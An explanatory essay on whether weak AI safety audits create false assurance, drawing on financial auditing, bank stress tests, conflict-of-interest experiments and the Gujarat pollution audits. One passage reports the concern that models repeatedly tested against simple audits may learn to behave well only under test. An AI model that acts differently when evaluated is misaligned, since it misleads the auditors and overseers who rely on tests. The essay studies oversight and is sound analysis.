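# Whether weak AI safety audits create false assurance

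## What a weak AI safety audit is, and what it is compared with

An AI safety audit examines a company's AI systems, or how the company manages their risks, against stated criteria. The auditor reaches a conclusion that other people can use, such as a customer choosing a supplier, an insurer setting a premium, or a court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care. AI auditing borrows from older kinds of auditing. British law began requiring company directors to issue audited accounts to investors in 1844, as Mökander recounts in *Auditing of AI* (2023), and workplace safety audits also date back to nineteenth-century Britain. AI auditors have no comparable set of settled rules on who may do the work, what they must examine, and what follows from a bad result.

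Demand for AI auditors has nevertheless grown quickly. In September 2026 California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors, and nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement in favour of independent evaluation, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The heads of leading AI companies also committed to outside evaluation after AI agents attacked the websites of real businesses and governments during hacking tests.

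People who want more scrutiny of AI companies disagree about the value of weak audits. When OpenAI announced in November 2026 that four outside organisations would assess its internal models, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI would in many cases approve the members of the assessing teams and choose which employees they could interview. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) A harsher complaint is that an audit almost anyone can pass is worse than no audit, because it persuades people that somebody has checked. Defenders reply that an imperfect audit is a start. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends the best of current practice as a baseline for developers of the most capable systems, with stricter levels to follow as methods improve. Several of the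 paper's many authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the four that OpenAI chose.

### Commitments, evaluations, audits and certificates

A developer may promise never to release a model that gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon. That promise is a commitment, and outsiders learn from it only what the company's managers were willing to say. Testers may then question the model to find out how much help it gives. This is an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. An audit is a check on whether those tests can support the promise. The auditor asks whether the testers tried hard enough, whether the company released the same model that they tested, and whether its managers would have held the model back after a bad result. The auditor then judges the answers against the criteria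 and writes a conclusion. A certificate reduces that conclusion to a mark the company can show to others, often without the auditor's reasons and doubts or a list of what the auditor did not see.

Definitions of "audit" vary. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any measurement of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it, and reserve "audit" for work based on deep access to non-public information. They wrote that, by this standard, auditing of the most advanced AI did not yet exist, although they counted METR's review of Anthropic's own report on sabotage risk among the first examples at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

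Auditors also differ in how independent they are of the company. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) sorts them into first parties, who work inside the firm, second parties, who work for it under contract, and third parties, who have no contract with it. Under this definition, an organisation that assesses OpenAI under an agreement with OpenAI is a second party, but most companies, and Brundage and colleagues, would call it a third party. Readers therefore cannot infer from the phrase "third-party audit" in a press release that the auditor is free of the firm's money or favour. Internal auditors have the advantage of seeing the whole system before release, when they can still change it, but the public cannot check their reports.

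### Four ways an audit can be weak

A weak audit is one that unsafe firms or systems pass nearly as often as safe ones. An audit's length and expense do not determine whether it is weak, and neither does its pass rate alone, because most firms in an industry might be careful. There are four common reasons why a dangerous system might get the same result as a safe one.

An audit can be weak because its scope is too narrow. An auditor who studies a model in isolation will miss dangers that come from the software around it, staff who override its safeguards, or a later update. Brundage and colleagues found that AI assessments at the end of 2025 mostly examined models at a single point in time, with little attention to safety culture or how companies govern risk. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AutoGPT, an early 2023 program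 that linked several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. The paper argues that auditors looking at the current uses of a text generator had no reason to test for this, and that none did.

An audit that is broad in scope may still apply lenient criteria. The easiest criteria to meet are those the firm writes for itself. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms, the auditor must verify that a platform assessed its own risks and that its remedies fit its findings, but does not have to assess the risks separately. AI law has a similar gap. Brundage and colleagues note that existing rules generally require developers to have some safety policy but seldom specify what it must achieve, so a firm with a modest policy can comply with it fully.

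The weakness critics raised most often in 2026 was that auditors depend on the firms they audit. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess, which can create a conflict of interest. *Question mark over AI giants’ audits*, an opinion column in the Financial Express, likens the arrangement to a drug company that funds a trial, picks the investigators and decides which findings to publish. Even an assessor who takes no fee may still need the company's goodwill to get access to the next model.

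Finally, an audit may be weak because failing it has no consequence. Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union. In their 89-page report of July 2020, the auditors sharply criticised the company's handling of hate speech and election misinformation, and called its decision to leave up certain posts by President Trump a significant setback for civil rights. Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, replied that Facebook would adopt more of the auditors' proposals but not all of them, and nothing obliged it to do more. The audit was therefore weak even though the auditors showed independence and found serious faults.

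Manheim and colleagues describe a less visible way to remove the possibility of failure. If the developer quietly repairs each fault as the auditor finds it, the public learns only that the final version passed. They want auditors to report such faults even after the repair, much as an accountant reports a material misstatement. Quiet repair does make clients safer when security firms attack their networks to find holes, but an examination that improves a product this way can still give outsiders poor evidence about it.

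An audit can avoid these defects. In March 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit published an audit of nine algorithms used by Dutch government agencies. It judged them against a framework that anyone can download and found that six did not meet the requirements. However, the auditors had government authority to examine government systems, and a private auditor at an AI company could expect less cooperation.

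### Three comparisons

Whether a weak audit does harm depends on what would have happened otherwise, and writers on the subject compare it with at least three alternatives.

The simplest comparison is with no audit. It is hard to show that a weak audit leaves people worse off than none, because even a weak audit sometimes finds something. According to Brundage and colleagues, government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. Those tests fell well short of a full audit. To prove harm, a critic must show that weak audits make someone less cautious, and that this outweighs such gains.

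A weak audit is clearly worse than a strong one that someone could carry out today, and hardly anyone disputes this. Most of the complaints about OpenAI's assessors make this comparison. Mother Jones, for example, compares the arrangement with a truly independent investigation and with the access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. If the complaints are accurate, OpenAI should have agreed to more, but they don't establish that it should have agreed to no assessment at all.

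The remaining alternative is a strong law that the weak audit may delay. In an invented example, such a law would prevent 60 accidents and has an even chance of passing, so the expected number prevented is 30. Weak audits would prevent 10 accidents if there is no law, and no additional accidents if there is one. If the audits make legislators complacent and cut the law's chances to 40 percent, the expected number prevented is still 30 (24 by the law and 6 by the audits). The audits do net harm if the law's chances fall below 40 percent and help if they stay above it. Whether a weak audit does net harm can therefore depend on a political forecast, even when everyone agrees about the audit's quality.

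The history of financial auditing offers some support to both sides. When English law first required financial audits in the mid-nineteenth century, auditors had no organised profession or uniform standards, so a poor start did not prevent improvement. But in the United States, independent auditing became standard in the financial markets only in the 1930s, after the crash of 1929 led Congress to require it. Brundage and colleagues expect early habits in AI auditing to shape what later regulators can realistically demand. Those habits could give legislators a tested method to adopt, or they could lead the industry to treat a low standard as normal.

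### From "audit-washing" to "actively harmful"

People suspected auditors of supplying comfort more than knowledge long before AI auditing existed. Michael Power, in *The Audit Society* (1997), called financial auditing a "ritual of verification". Mökander sees some value in the ritual, since regular and open procedures can build trust between parties with opposed interests. But he also warns, citing Allford and Carson's 2015 work on industrial safety, that safety audits can turn into box-ticking and create a false sense of security that makes accidents more likely.

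*AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a 2022 German Marshall Fund paper by Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu, developed the criticism in AI policy that weak audits create false assurance. They modelled the term "audit-washing" on greenwashing and ethics-washing, in which a company claims credit for work it has not done. They wrote that a badly designed audit is "at best meaningless" and at worst excuses the harms it was supposed to reduce. They welcomed the growing demand for audits and asked legislators to specify who audits, what they examine, for what purpose and by what standard.

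Their evidence is a set of case histories. The US Federal Trade Commission often requires a company that has violated privacy to obtain outside assessments of its privacy program, and Google submitted one suggesting perfect compliance during a period when courts had ruled against its services. HireVue, which sells AI tools for hiring, advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit, until critics questioned the auditors' independence and the scope of their work. Anyone who wanted to read the result had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. These cases show that firms can obtain clean or harmless results while serious problems persist, but they offer much less evidence on whether anybody was fooled. In the longest case, Facebook's civil rights audit, the report produced damning headlines, and the civil rights groups that had pressed for the audit doubted from the start that the company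 would act. Nobody in these cases measured what customers or officials came to believe, or how that changed what they did.

Others took up the idea without adding measurements. Hartmann and colleagues linked audit-washing specifically to contracted auditors, who may cater to their clients. Apollo Research, whose business is evaluation, conceded in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* that audits carry risks of false confidence and safety-washing.

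The strongest wording is in the preprint of *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024), which stated without qualification that creating auditing standards was "actively harmful" because it multiplies inconsistent standards that nobody pays attention to. This argument is about fragmentation and would hold even if no customer ever read an audit. The 2025 journal version broadened the criticism to "current approaches" in general, but said only that they "can be" actively harmful.

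In the body of their 2025 article, Manheim and colleagues describe several other ways weak audits could cause harm. Developers who repeatedly test a model against simple audits may train it to behave well only under test, and passing may make them complacent. Companies may also use voluntary frameworks to forestall regulation, and the article describes Microsoft's Responsible AI Maturity Model as a clear attempt to do so. All of this is plausible. Manheim and colleagues support it with argument and with parallels from industries such as mining and chocolate, where they say audits have put protecting reputations ahead of substance and have often failed even to protect reputations. They state that they generated and analysed no datasets. One convincing mechanism is enough to show that weak audits "can be" harmful, but showing that they usually are would require evidence of how often the mechanism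 operates, which the article does not supply. Manheim and colleagues propose a standing board to set and revise audit standards, so they too want better audits rather than none.

### What the charge requires

A weak audit leaves people less safe than no audit only if the auditor detects little, people then read more into the pass than the evidence supports, and someone therefore acts less carefully than they would have without the audit. For example, a hospital might buy a diagnostic system because it is certified, and cancel the trial on its own patients that would have exposed a fault the auditor missed.

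A weak audit reduces protection only if someone believes it and drops a safeguard they would otherwise have kept. If a hospital knows the certificate is worthless and runs its own trial anyway, the audit has done no damage beyond the money it cost. A hospital that believes the certificate but never ran trials has lost no protection either. The person who relaxes may not be a customer. An insurer may stop sending an engineer, an official may close a file, a legislator may drop a bill, or a manager at the developer may release the model sooner because it passed. In each case the critic needs to know what that person would have done without the audit, and the case histories of audit-washing record almost none of this.

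## What a pass tells the people who rely on it

A hospital that learns its diagnostic system has passed an audit should become more confident that the system is safe only to the extent that an unsafe system would probably have failed. The hospital can calculate this increase with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

### The arithmetic of a pass

The calculation needs three quantities: the share of systems that are safe before anyone audits them (s), the share of safe systems that pass (g), and the share of unsafe systems that pass (u). The chance that a system is safe, given that it passed, is

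s × g ÷ [s × g + (1 − s) × u]

The chance that a system that passed an audit is safe equals the number of safe systems that pass divided by the number of all systems that pass. Suppose 700 of 1,000 hypothetical systems are safe, and 98 percent of the safe ones (686) pass. If 90 percent of the unsafe systems (270) also pass a weak audit, a system that passed has a 72 percent chance of being safe (686 out of 956). If only 20 percent of the unsafe systems (60) pass a strict audit, the chance is 92 percent (686 out of 746). A well-informed reader who learns that a system passed the weak audit therefore raises their estimate that it is safe from 70 percent to 72 percent. A reader who mistakes the weak audit for the strict one raises it to 92 percent, and the extra 20 points are false assurance.

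What people do with these beliefs depends on the stakes. Suppose deploying a safe system brings a gain of 1, deploying an unsafe one brings a loss of 4, and leaving a system unused brings 0. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026), a paper on checking AI-written documents, gives the rule for this kind of choice. Accepting something after a pass is worthwhile only if the chance that it is reliable is at least L ÷ (V + L), where V is the gain from accepting something reliable and L is the loss from accepting something unreliable. Here that threshold is 4 ÷ 5, or 80 percent.

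Without an audit, people know only that 70 percent of systems are safe. Deploying all of them would lose an average of 0.5 per system (0.7 − 4 × 0.3), so nobody deploys and the value is 0. With the strict audit, people deploy the systems that pass and gain an average of 0.45 per system audited (0.686 − 4 × 0.06). The weak audit does no harm if people know how weak it is. Only 72 percent of the systems that pass it are safe, and deployment isn't worthwhile below 80 percent, so they still deploy nothing. People who mistake the weak audit for a strict one deploy every system that passes and lose an average of 0.39 per system audited (0.686 − 4 × 0.27).

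The result changes if 90 percent of systems are safe. People would then deploy even without an audit, and gain 0.50 on average. The weak audit raises this slightly, to 0.52, because a tenth of the unsafe systems fail it. Keeping those out of use saves more than people lose by not using the few safe systems that also fail.

| Average value per system | 70 percent of systems are safe | 90 percent of systems are safe |
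|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0 | 0.50 |
| Weak audit, read correctly | 0 | 0.52 |
| Weak audit, mistaken for strict | −0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strict audit, read correctly | 0.45 | 0.80 |

At 90 percent, people who overrate the weak audit still put the chance that a passing system is safe at 98 percent when it is really 91. The mistake does them no harm because they would have deployed the system anyway.

### When a misread pass does harm

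In this example, a weak audit leaves people worse off than no audit only if three conditions hold: they would not have deployed the system without the audit, they overrate the audit enough to believe that a system that passes has at least an 80 percent chance of being safe, and the true chance is below 80 percent. Even a fairly poor audit can raise the true chance to 80 percent. When 70 percent of systems are safe, a pass justifies deployment as long as no more than 57 percent of unsafe systems pass.

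Whether a weak audit helps or harms depends partly on who decides to deploy. The loss of 4 from deploying an unsafe system may fall mostly on patients or bystanders, leaving the company that makes the decision with a loss of only 1. For that company, deployment is worthwhile whenever the chance of safety is above 50 percent. If 70 percent of systems are safe and there is no audit, the company deploys them all, and the total loss to everyone averages 0.5 per system. A system that fails the weak audit has only a 32 percent chance of being safe (14 out of 44), so the company withholds it, and the average loss falls to 0.39. That same loss would be a harm if the decision-makers were cautious, because without an audit they would deploy nothing and lose nothing. Critics who say that weak audits are worse than nothing therefore have a better case where buyers or officials hold systems back until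 they see evidence of safety than where developers would release everything without an audit.

Even when most systems are safe, a weak audit can do harm if it replaces a better check. The hospital in the earlier case, where 90 percent of systems are safe, might be able to run its own trial that is as accurate as the strict audit and reduces its gain by 0.1. With no audit, it would run the trial and gain 0.70 on average. If it mistook a pass from a weak audit for a pass from a strict one, it would believe that only about 2 percent of passing systems are unsafe, too few to justify a trial. It would then skip the trial and gain 0.52. A hospital that read the weak audit correctly would know that 9 percent of passing systems are unsafe and would run the trial.

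Even a pass in a good audit may not justify deployment when the stakes are higher. If deploying an unsafe system causes a loss of 20 instead of 4, deployment is worthwhile only if the system is more than 95 percent likely to be safe, and a pass in the strict audit puts that likelihood at 92 percent. The feared losses from the most advanced AI are very large, so people can rely too much on an audit even when the auditor has done careful work.

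These figures are invented. Nobody knows what share of real AI systems is safe or how many unsafe ones would pass a given audit, and readers can seldom estimate either from a certificate. An audit can also become weaker without anyone lowering the standard. Bańka and Chudziak consider a reviewer who checks a fixed number of randomly chosen claims in a document that contains a few false ones. If 2 of 40 claims are false, a reviewer who checks 5 will miss both 76 percent of the time.

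The model was tested on documents assembled from claims that people had already labelled as supported or not, and half of the documents had no errors. When each flawed document had 2 false claims and the reviewer checked 5 claims per document, lengthening the documents from 10 claims to 80 raised the share of flawed documents that passed from 22 percent to 88 percent. The share of all documents that passed rose from 61 percent to 94 percent, but the chance that a passing document was free of errors fell from 82 percent to 53 percent. Keeping that chance at 80 percent or more would take 5 checks in a document of 10 claims and 40 checks in a document of 80.

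The experiment assumes a reviewer who never misjudges a claim and picks claims at random. A real auditor makes mistakes but also knows where to look, so the numbers do not apply to AI companies. The trend probably does, because an auditor who has the same few weeks each year to examine a company's growing number of products will miss more problems, while the certificate will look the same.

### Whether readers discount weak assurance

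The harm in the example comes from people overrating the audit, so it matters how well real readers judge an audit's worth. Accountants have studied this for some fifty years as the "expectation gap", the difference between what the public expects of auditors and what auditors do or can reasonably do. In *The audit expectation gap*, Quick (2020) reviewed dozens of surveys from around the world and found gaps nearly everywhere, most often over whether auditors should detect fraud.

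The surveys suggest that many readers do not know what an audit covers. ACCA (2019), a professional body for accountants, found that only 34 percent of the public could correctly identify the auditor's role, which is to give an opinion on whether a company's accounts present a true and fair view and are free of material mistakes. In a 2012 American study that Quick summarises, many investors, professionals included, wrongly believed that auditors had checked information outside the financial statements. Judges and jurors also differ widely from auditors in their view of what auditors do, so courts may misread an AI audit too.

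However, an expectation gap can exist without false assurance. Quick reports a 1994 survey in which 71 percent of American investors wanted auditors to guarantee that accounts contained no material misstatement due to fraud. Investors can want a guarantee without believing they have one, and those who want more than auditors provide may trust them less. A 1993 study in New Zealand attributed half of the gap to duties that the public could reasonably expect but that the standards did not require, 16 percent to auditors who fell short of the standards, and only 34 percent to unreasonable expectations. Quick also warns that respondents to these surveys can easily guess what the researcher is after, which may bias their answers.

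Very few of the surveys connect the gap to anything people did. One exception in Quick's review is a 2009 study of bank loan officers in Iran, in which those with larger gaps made worse lending decisions. Misreading audits may have led to those decisions, but officers who misunderstand audits may also be less skilled in general.

*Managing Expectations* (Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the question because its experiment compared a weaker form of assurance with a stronger one. Companies that publish reports on their environmental and social record can hire an auditor to give "reasonable" assurance, the level American law requires for public companies' accounts, or "limited" assurance, which takes much less work. An auditor who gives limited assurance says only that they found nothing to suggest a material misstatement. Most large American companies that buy assurance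 for these reports choose the limited kind.

The researchers showed a company's disclosure about its water management to MBA students, who stood in for ordinary investors, and to auditors with an average of almost nine years' experience. Everyone saw the same disclosure, but some learned that it had received limited assurance and others that it had received reasonable assurance. The students had less confidence in the disclosure when it had limited assurance, but they were still significantly more confident in it than the auditors were. With reasonable assurance, this gap disappeared. The experiment used the auditors' confidence as the benchmark. Auditors could be wrong about how much their work reveals, but they know better than MBA students how much checking limited assurance involves.

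Partial discounting of this kind may not be enough to prevent harm. In the example where 70 percent of systems are safe, a reader might suspect that the weak audit is not a strict one and guess that 55 percent of unsafe systems pass it, halfway between the strict audit's 20 percent and the true figure of 90 percent. This reader would put the chance that a passing system is safe at just under 81 percent, deploy it, and lose the same amount as a reader who suspected nothing.

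Clearer wording may help. An earlier paper, *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels*, found that readers could not tell limited from reasonable assurance unless the report compared the two. Limited assurance reports now typically include a warning that the work was much narrower than a full examination, which may be why the MBA students did better. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to state a level of assurance so that readers know how far to rely on the result and which assumptions remain untested.

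Longer explanations can also backfire. In a 1991 British study that Quick describes, MBA students who read an expanded audit report raised their expectations even about matters it did not cover. AI audits pose a further difficulty because they are new. Bhaskar and colleagues cite evidence that investors tend to put too much confidence in unfamiliar kinds of disclosure and that the expectation gap narrows as they learn. Even for financial audits, it is unclear whether the gap has narrowed. ACCA saw little evidence that it had since the term "expectation gap" was first used, while studies in Quick's review found that it had narrowed in Britain and widened slightly in New Zealand.

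### Warning people about a conflicted adviser

Readers might also discount a pass because they know the auditor had a reason to be lenient. Laws often rely on this kind of discounting, requiring advisers to disclose their conflicts of interest and leaving the public to draw its own conclusions. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether disclosure protects people.

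Researchers recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University to play a guessing game with six jars of coins. Some students were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for guessing closer to its value. The others were advisers, who could examine the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator. In one group, the advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two groups, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. The researchers disclosed this conflict to the estimators in only one of those two groups, in large bold type directly under the advice.

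The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested $16.48, advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $20.16, and advisers with a disclosed conflict suggested $24.16. Disclosure therefore made the advice about $4 less accurate. Estimators who read the warning moved only about $2.50 further from the advice they received than estimators who had no warning, a difference small enough to be chance. Their average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69. They also earned less per round than unwarned estimators ($1.25 against $1.59), while their advisers earned more ($1.86 against $1.50), though neither difference was quite statistically significant.

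Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the worse advice. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the estimator to discount what they say, and they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

The jars were not ideal because students tended to guess too low, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them towards the right answer. The average guess in the disclosed group, $18.14, was almost perfect, and the estimators lost money because their individual guesses were so scattered. In his dissertation of the same title, Cain describes a second experiment meant to correct this, in which 261 people estimated house sale prices from detailed information. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,500 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $236,000, and those who had to disclose their conflict in their own handwriting about $255,000.

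Other researchers have found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers had a reputation to protect, when recipients could punish bad advice, or when advisers followed a professional norm of putting clients first. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) replies that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. In one of them, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and recipients later learned that the advice had fallen outside it. Most real advisers can plausibly claim an honest mistake, and many are biased without realising it. Cain is defending his own earlier work here, but the point applies well to AI auditors. A dangerous system may run for years before anything goes wrong, and when it does, the auditor can often say that nobody could have foreseen it.

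Exaggeration applies less well to audits. An adviser who expects distrust can raise a suggested price from $20 to $24, but an auditor cannot strengthen a pass, although the report around it could become more glowing. The experiments' finding that people do not correct enough for a bias they know about applies better. Cain's dissertation describes another study, of 112 students, in which a suggested answer pulled people's estimates towards it, and warnings that its source wanted them to answer too high or too low had no significant effect. If buyers of AI behave in the same way, disclosing that the developer paid for the audit will not lower their confidence to the level the evidence supports.

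### The bank stress tests of 2009, 2010 and 2011

Bank investors have much more at stake than readers in laboratory studies. Between 2009 and 2011, American and European regulators gave investors stress test results of very different quality. A stress test estimates whether a bank would still have enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, if the economy got much worse.

In early 2009, American regulators examined the country's 19 largest bank holding companies simultaneously. Bernanke (2009), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, called the review unprecedented in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*. The regulators' harsher scenario assumed that banks would lose about 9 percent of the value of their loans in two years, a higher rate than in the Great Depression. They told 10 of the 19 companies to raise a total of about $75 billion. By November those 10 had increased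 their common equity, the most reliable form of capital, by more than $77 billion, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (2009).

The European test of July 2010 covered 91 banks, and only seven failed. To pass, a bank had to keep its Tier 1 capital, a broader measure that includes common equity, above 6 percent of its risk-weighted assets. *EU bank stress tests*, an analysis from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), shows how mild the toughest scenario was. The banks' combined ratio fell only from 10.3 percent to 9.2 percent, because the income they expected over the two years almost exactly offset their losses. The seven that failed needed €3.5 billion between them, a small fraction of what the Americans had demanded from 10 companies. Another 20 banks passed with ratios between 6 and 7 percent. The banks' capital also included about €197 billion from governments, as the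 Committee of European Banking Supervisors acknowledged when it published the results (CEBS, 2010). That support accounted for 1.2 percentage points of the combined ratio, more than the entire fall under the toughest scenario.

In 2011 a new body, the European Banking Authority, ran a stricter test, with a threshold of 5 percent and a narrower definition of capital. Based on the banks' figures for the end of 2010, 20 of the 90 banks would have fallen short, by a total of €26.8 billion (EBA 2011). But the authority also counted capital that banks raised in the first four months of 2011, so only eight failed.

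Some of the banks that passed were soon in serious trouble. Allied Irish Banks narrowly passed in 2010 with a ratio of 6.3 percent, according to Retail Banker International's *Just 7 of 91 European banks failed*, and Bank of Ireland also passed. Four months later Ireland had to accept a rescue from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund, largely because of its banks' losses, and in December the state took control of Allied Irish. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed comfortably in July 2011. By October it could no longer borrow enough to keep going, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg broke it up and guaranteed its debts. Dexia's immediate problem was a lack of short-term funding, but the test had measured capital, so its pass reflected the test's narrow scope as much as its low bar.

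Investors and commentators did not all trust the European results. Many critics argued that the 2010 test had been too easy as soon as the results appeared, according to The Global Treasurer's *EU Bank Stress Tests Receive Mixed Response from Industry* (2010). Analysts had expected 10 to 15 failures in 2011, and one told the Australian broadcaster SBS that the eight reported would not inspire much confidence. The American test was better received. Several banks sold large amounts of new shares within weeks, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas credited the release of the results with raising public confidence, although the Federal Reserve was judging its own work. The US Treasury had also promised capital to any of the 19 banks that could not raise it privately. That promise may have reassured investors as much as the test's severity did, and European banks had no common fund of this kind.

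This is closer to a weak audit that people read correctly than to one they mistake for strict. Sceptical investors still lost something, because they knew the test was lenient but not which of the banks that passed were unsound. They could distrust every pass a little, but the results gave them no reason to single out Dexia.

The European tests could have done harm even though investors doubted them, because others also relied on the results. Banks had to raise more capital if they failed, but the tests imposed no such requirement if they passed. The published scores cannot show whether supervisors would have pressed Allied Irish or Dexia harder without the tests.

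The banks neither chose nor paid their examiners, so client payment, the usual explanation for generous credit ratings, cannot explain the leniency of the European test. CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) names the committee itself, the European Central Bank, the European Commission and national supervisors as the bodies that ran the test. Officials had other reasons to prefer good results. National supervisors were helping to grade banks they had overseen for years, and a long list of failures could have started a panic or forced indebted governments to find the missing capital. An AI auditor on a public salary would not depend on the developer's money, but might face similar pressure from a government that had already bought the system or staked its industrial policy on the company.

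## Auditors chosen and paid by the audited firm

Most private auditors work for the firm they examine, which picks them, pays them and decides whether to hire them again. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that they knew of no audit market that worked differently. The European stress tests show that examiners can be lenient even when the firm doesn't pay them, but an auditor who depends on the firm's fees has a reason to be lenient in every audit.

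### How the client's money pushes results towards a pass

A firm gains from passing an audit whether or not its system is safe. If two auditors charge the same fee, the firm will prefer the one more likely to pass it. As firms learn which auditors are lenient, clients move to them from stricter ones. The average standard can then fall even if nobody takes a bribe and no auditor changes their methods, because lenient auditors do more of the audits.

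Price competition makes this worse. An auditor who has agreed on the result beforehand doesn't need to collect evidence, so they can charge less than an auditor who does the work. Auditors may also come to share a client's view without noticing. Duflo and colleagues cite the psychologist Max Bazerman and others, who argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

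Firms can benefit from choosing their auditor even if every auditor is honest. The strict audit in the earlier example passes 98 percent of safe systems and 20 percent of unsafe ones. A firm whose unsafe system fails can try a second auditor and keep the first result quiet. If the auditors make their mistakes independently, the firm has a 36 percent chance of at least one pass with two auditors and a 59 percent chance with four. If 70 percent of systems are safe and every firm tries up to four auditors, a system with a pass has just under an 80 percent chance of being safe, down from 92 percent. That is slightly too low to justify deployment in the example, although each audit is as strict as before. In practice, auditors tend to miss the same things, which makes shopping around less useful, but firms also know which auditors to approach first.

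The usual reply is that auditors have a reputation to protect. Nobody will pay for a certificate from an auditor known to pass everyone, so a sensible auditor should give up one client to keep the trust of the rest. Whether this prevents false passes depends on how likely people are to discover them, how soon, and how much of the auditor's income comes from one client.

Suppose an auditor has ten equally valuable clients. If the auditor fails one, that client leaves, but if the auditor wrongly passes it and people find out, all ten leave. An auditor who cares only about money will be honest if the chance of discovery is above 10 percent. But if discovery takes ten years, and the auditor discounts future income by 10 percent a year, the chance has to be above 26 percent.

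Some clients will also pay more for a strict auditor, because a pass from one is more convincing. In related work, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged higher prices even in Gujarat, the Indian state where they ran their experiment. But demand for such auditors was too weak to keep most audits there honest.

### The Gujarat pollution audits

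In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced India's first third-party environmental audits, because government inspections seemed to be failing to enforce pollution limits. Each year, factories likely to pollute heavily must hire a certified auditor, who visits three times, measures the pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator.

The rules look strict. Each team can audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm can audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. Auditors who file inaccurate reports can lose their certification, and plants that file no report can have their water and electricity cut off.

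The prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. Of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, they randomly chose 233 for the new system and left 240 under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees per audit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements,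 usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay instead depended on how accurate these back-checks showed them to be. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For one air pollutant, fine particles from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported that 93 percent of the plants met the legal limit, and 73 percent of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The back-checks found only 19 percent of readings in that range and 59 percent above the limit. Careless measurement would have scattered the errors in both directions, so these auditors appear to have invented numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

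The pattern was similar across all the pollutants.

| Pollution readings, all pollutants | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Met the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Met the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| False reports of compliance (the difference) | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. These figures also allow a rough real-world version of the calculation for a hospital reading a certificate. If auditors correctly reported every reading that met the limit, then under the old system they passed about 65 percent of the readings that broke it, and a reported pass was true about 66 percent of the time. Under the new system, those two figures were about 14 percent and 92 percent. The calculation is approximate because pollution can change between an audit and a back-check. The back-checked plants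 under the old system were also not a purely random sample, because the researchers gave priority to plants whose auditors worked under both systems.

Differences in skill between audit firms do not explain the result. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each audit firm's reports under the two systems across both years and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance under the new system.

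Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than that of plants under the old system. Nearly all of the reduction came from water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while air pollution barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the overall effect fell to 0.11.

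The share of readings that met the legal limit hardly rose, because the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters and most of them still exceeded the limit. The regulator's penalties probably explain this, since a moderately dirty plant risked little from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, compared with over 70 percent of cases where they found more than ten times the limit.

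Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The researchers doubt that ending client payment alone, which they did not test, would have achieved much. A plant that can still choose its auditor can choose a lenient one, even if somebody else pays. An auditor who earns more but faces no checks can keep the extra money without doing better audits.

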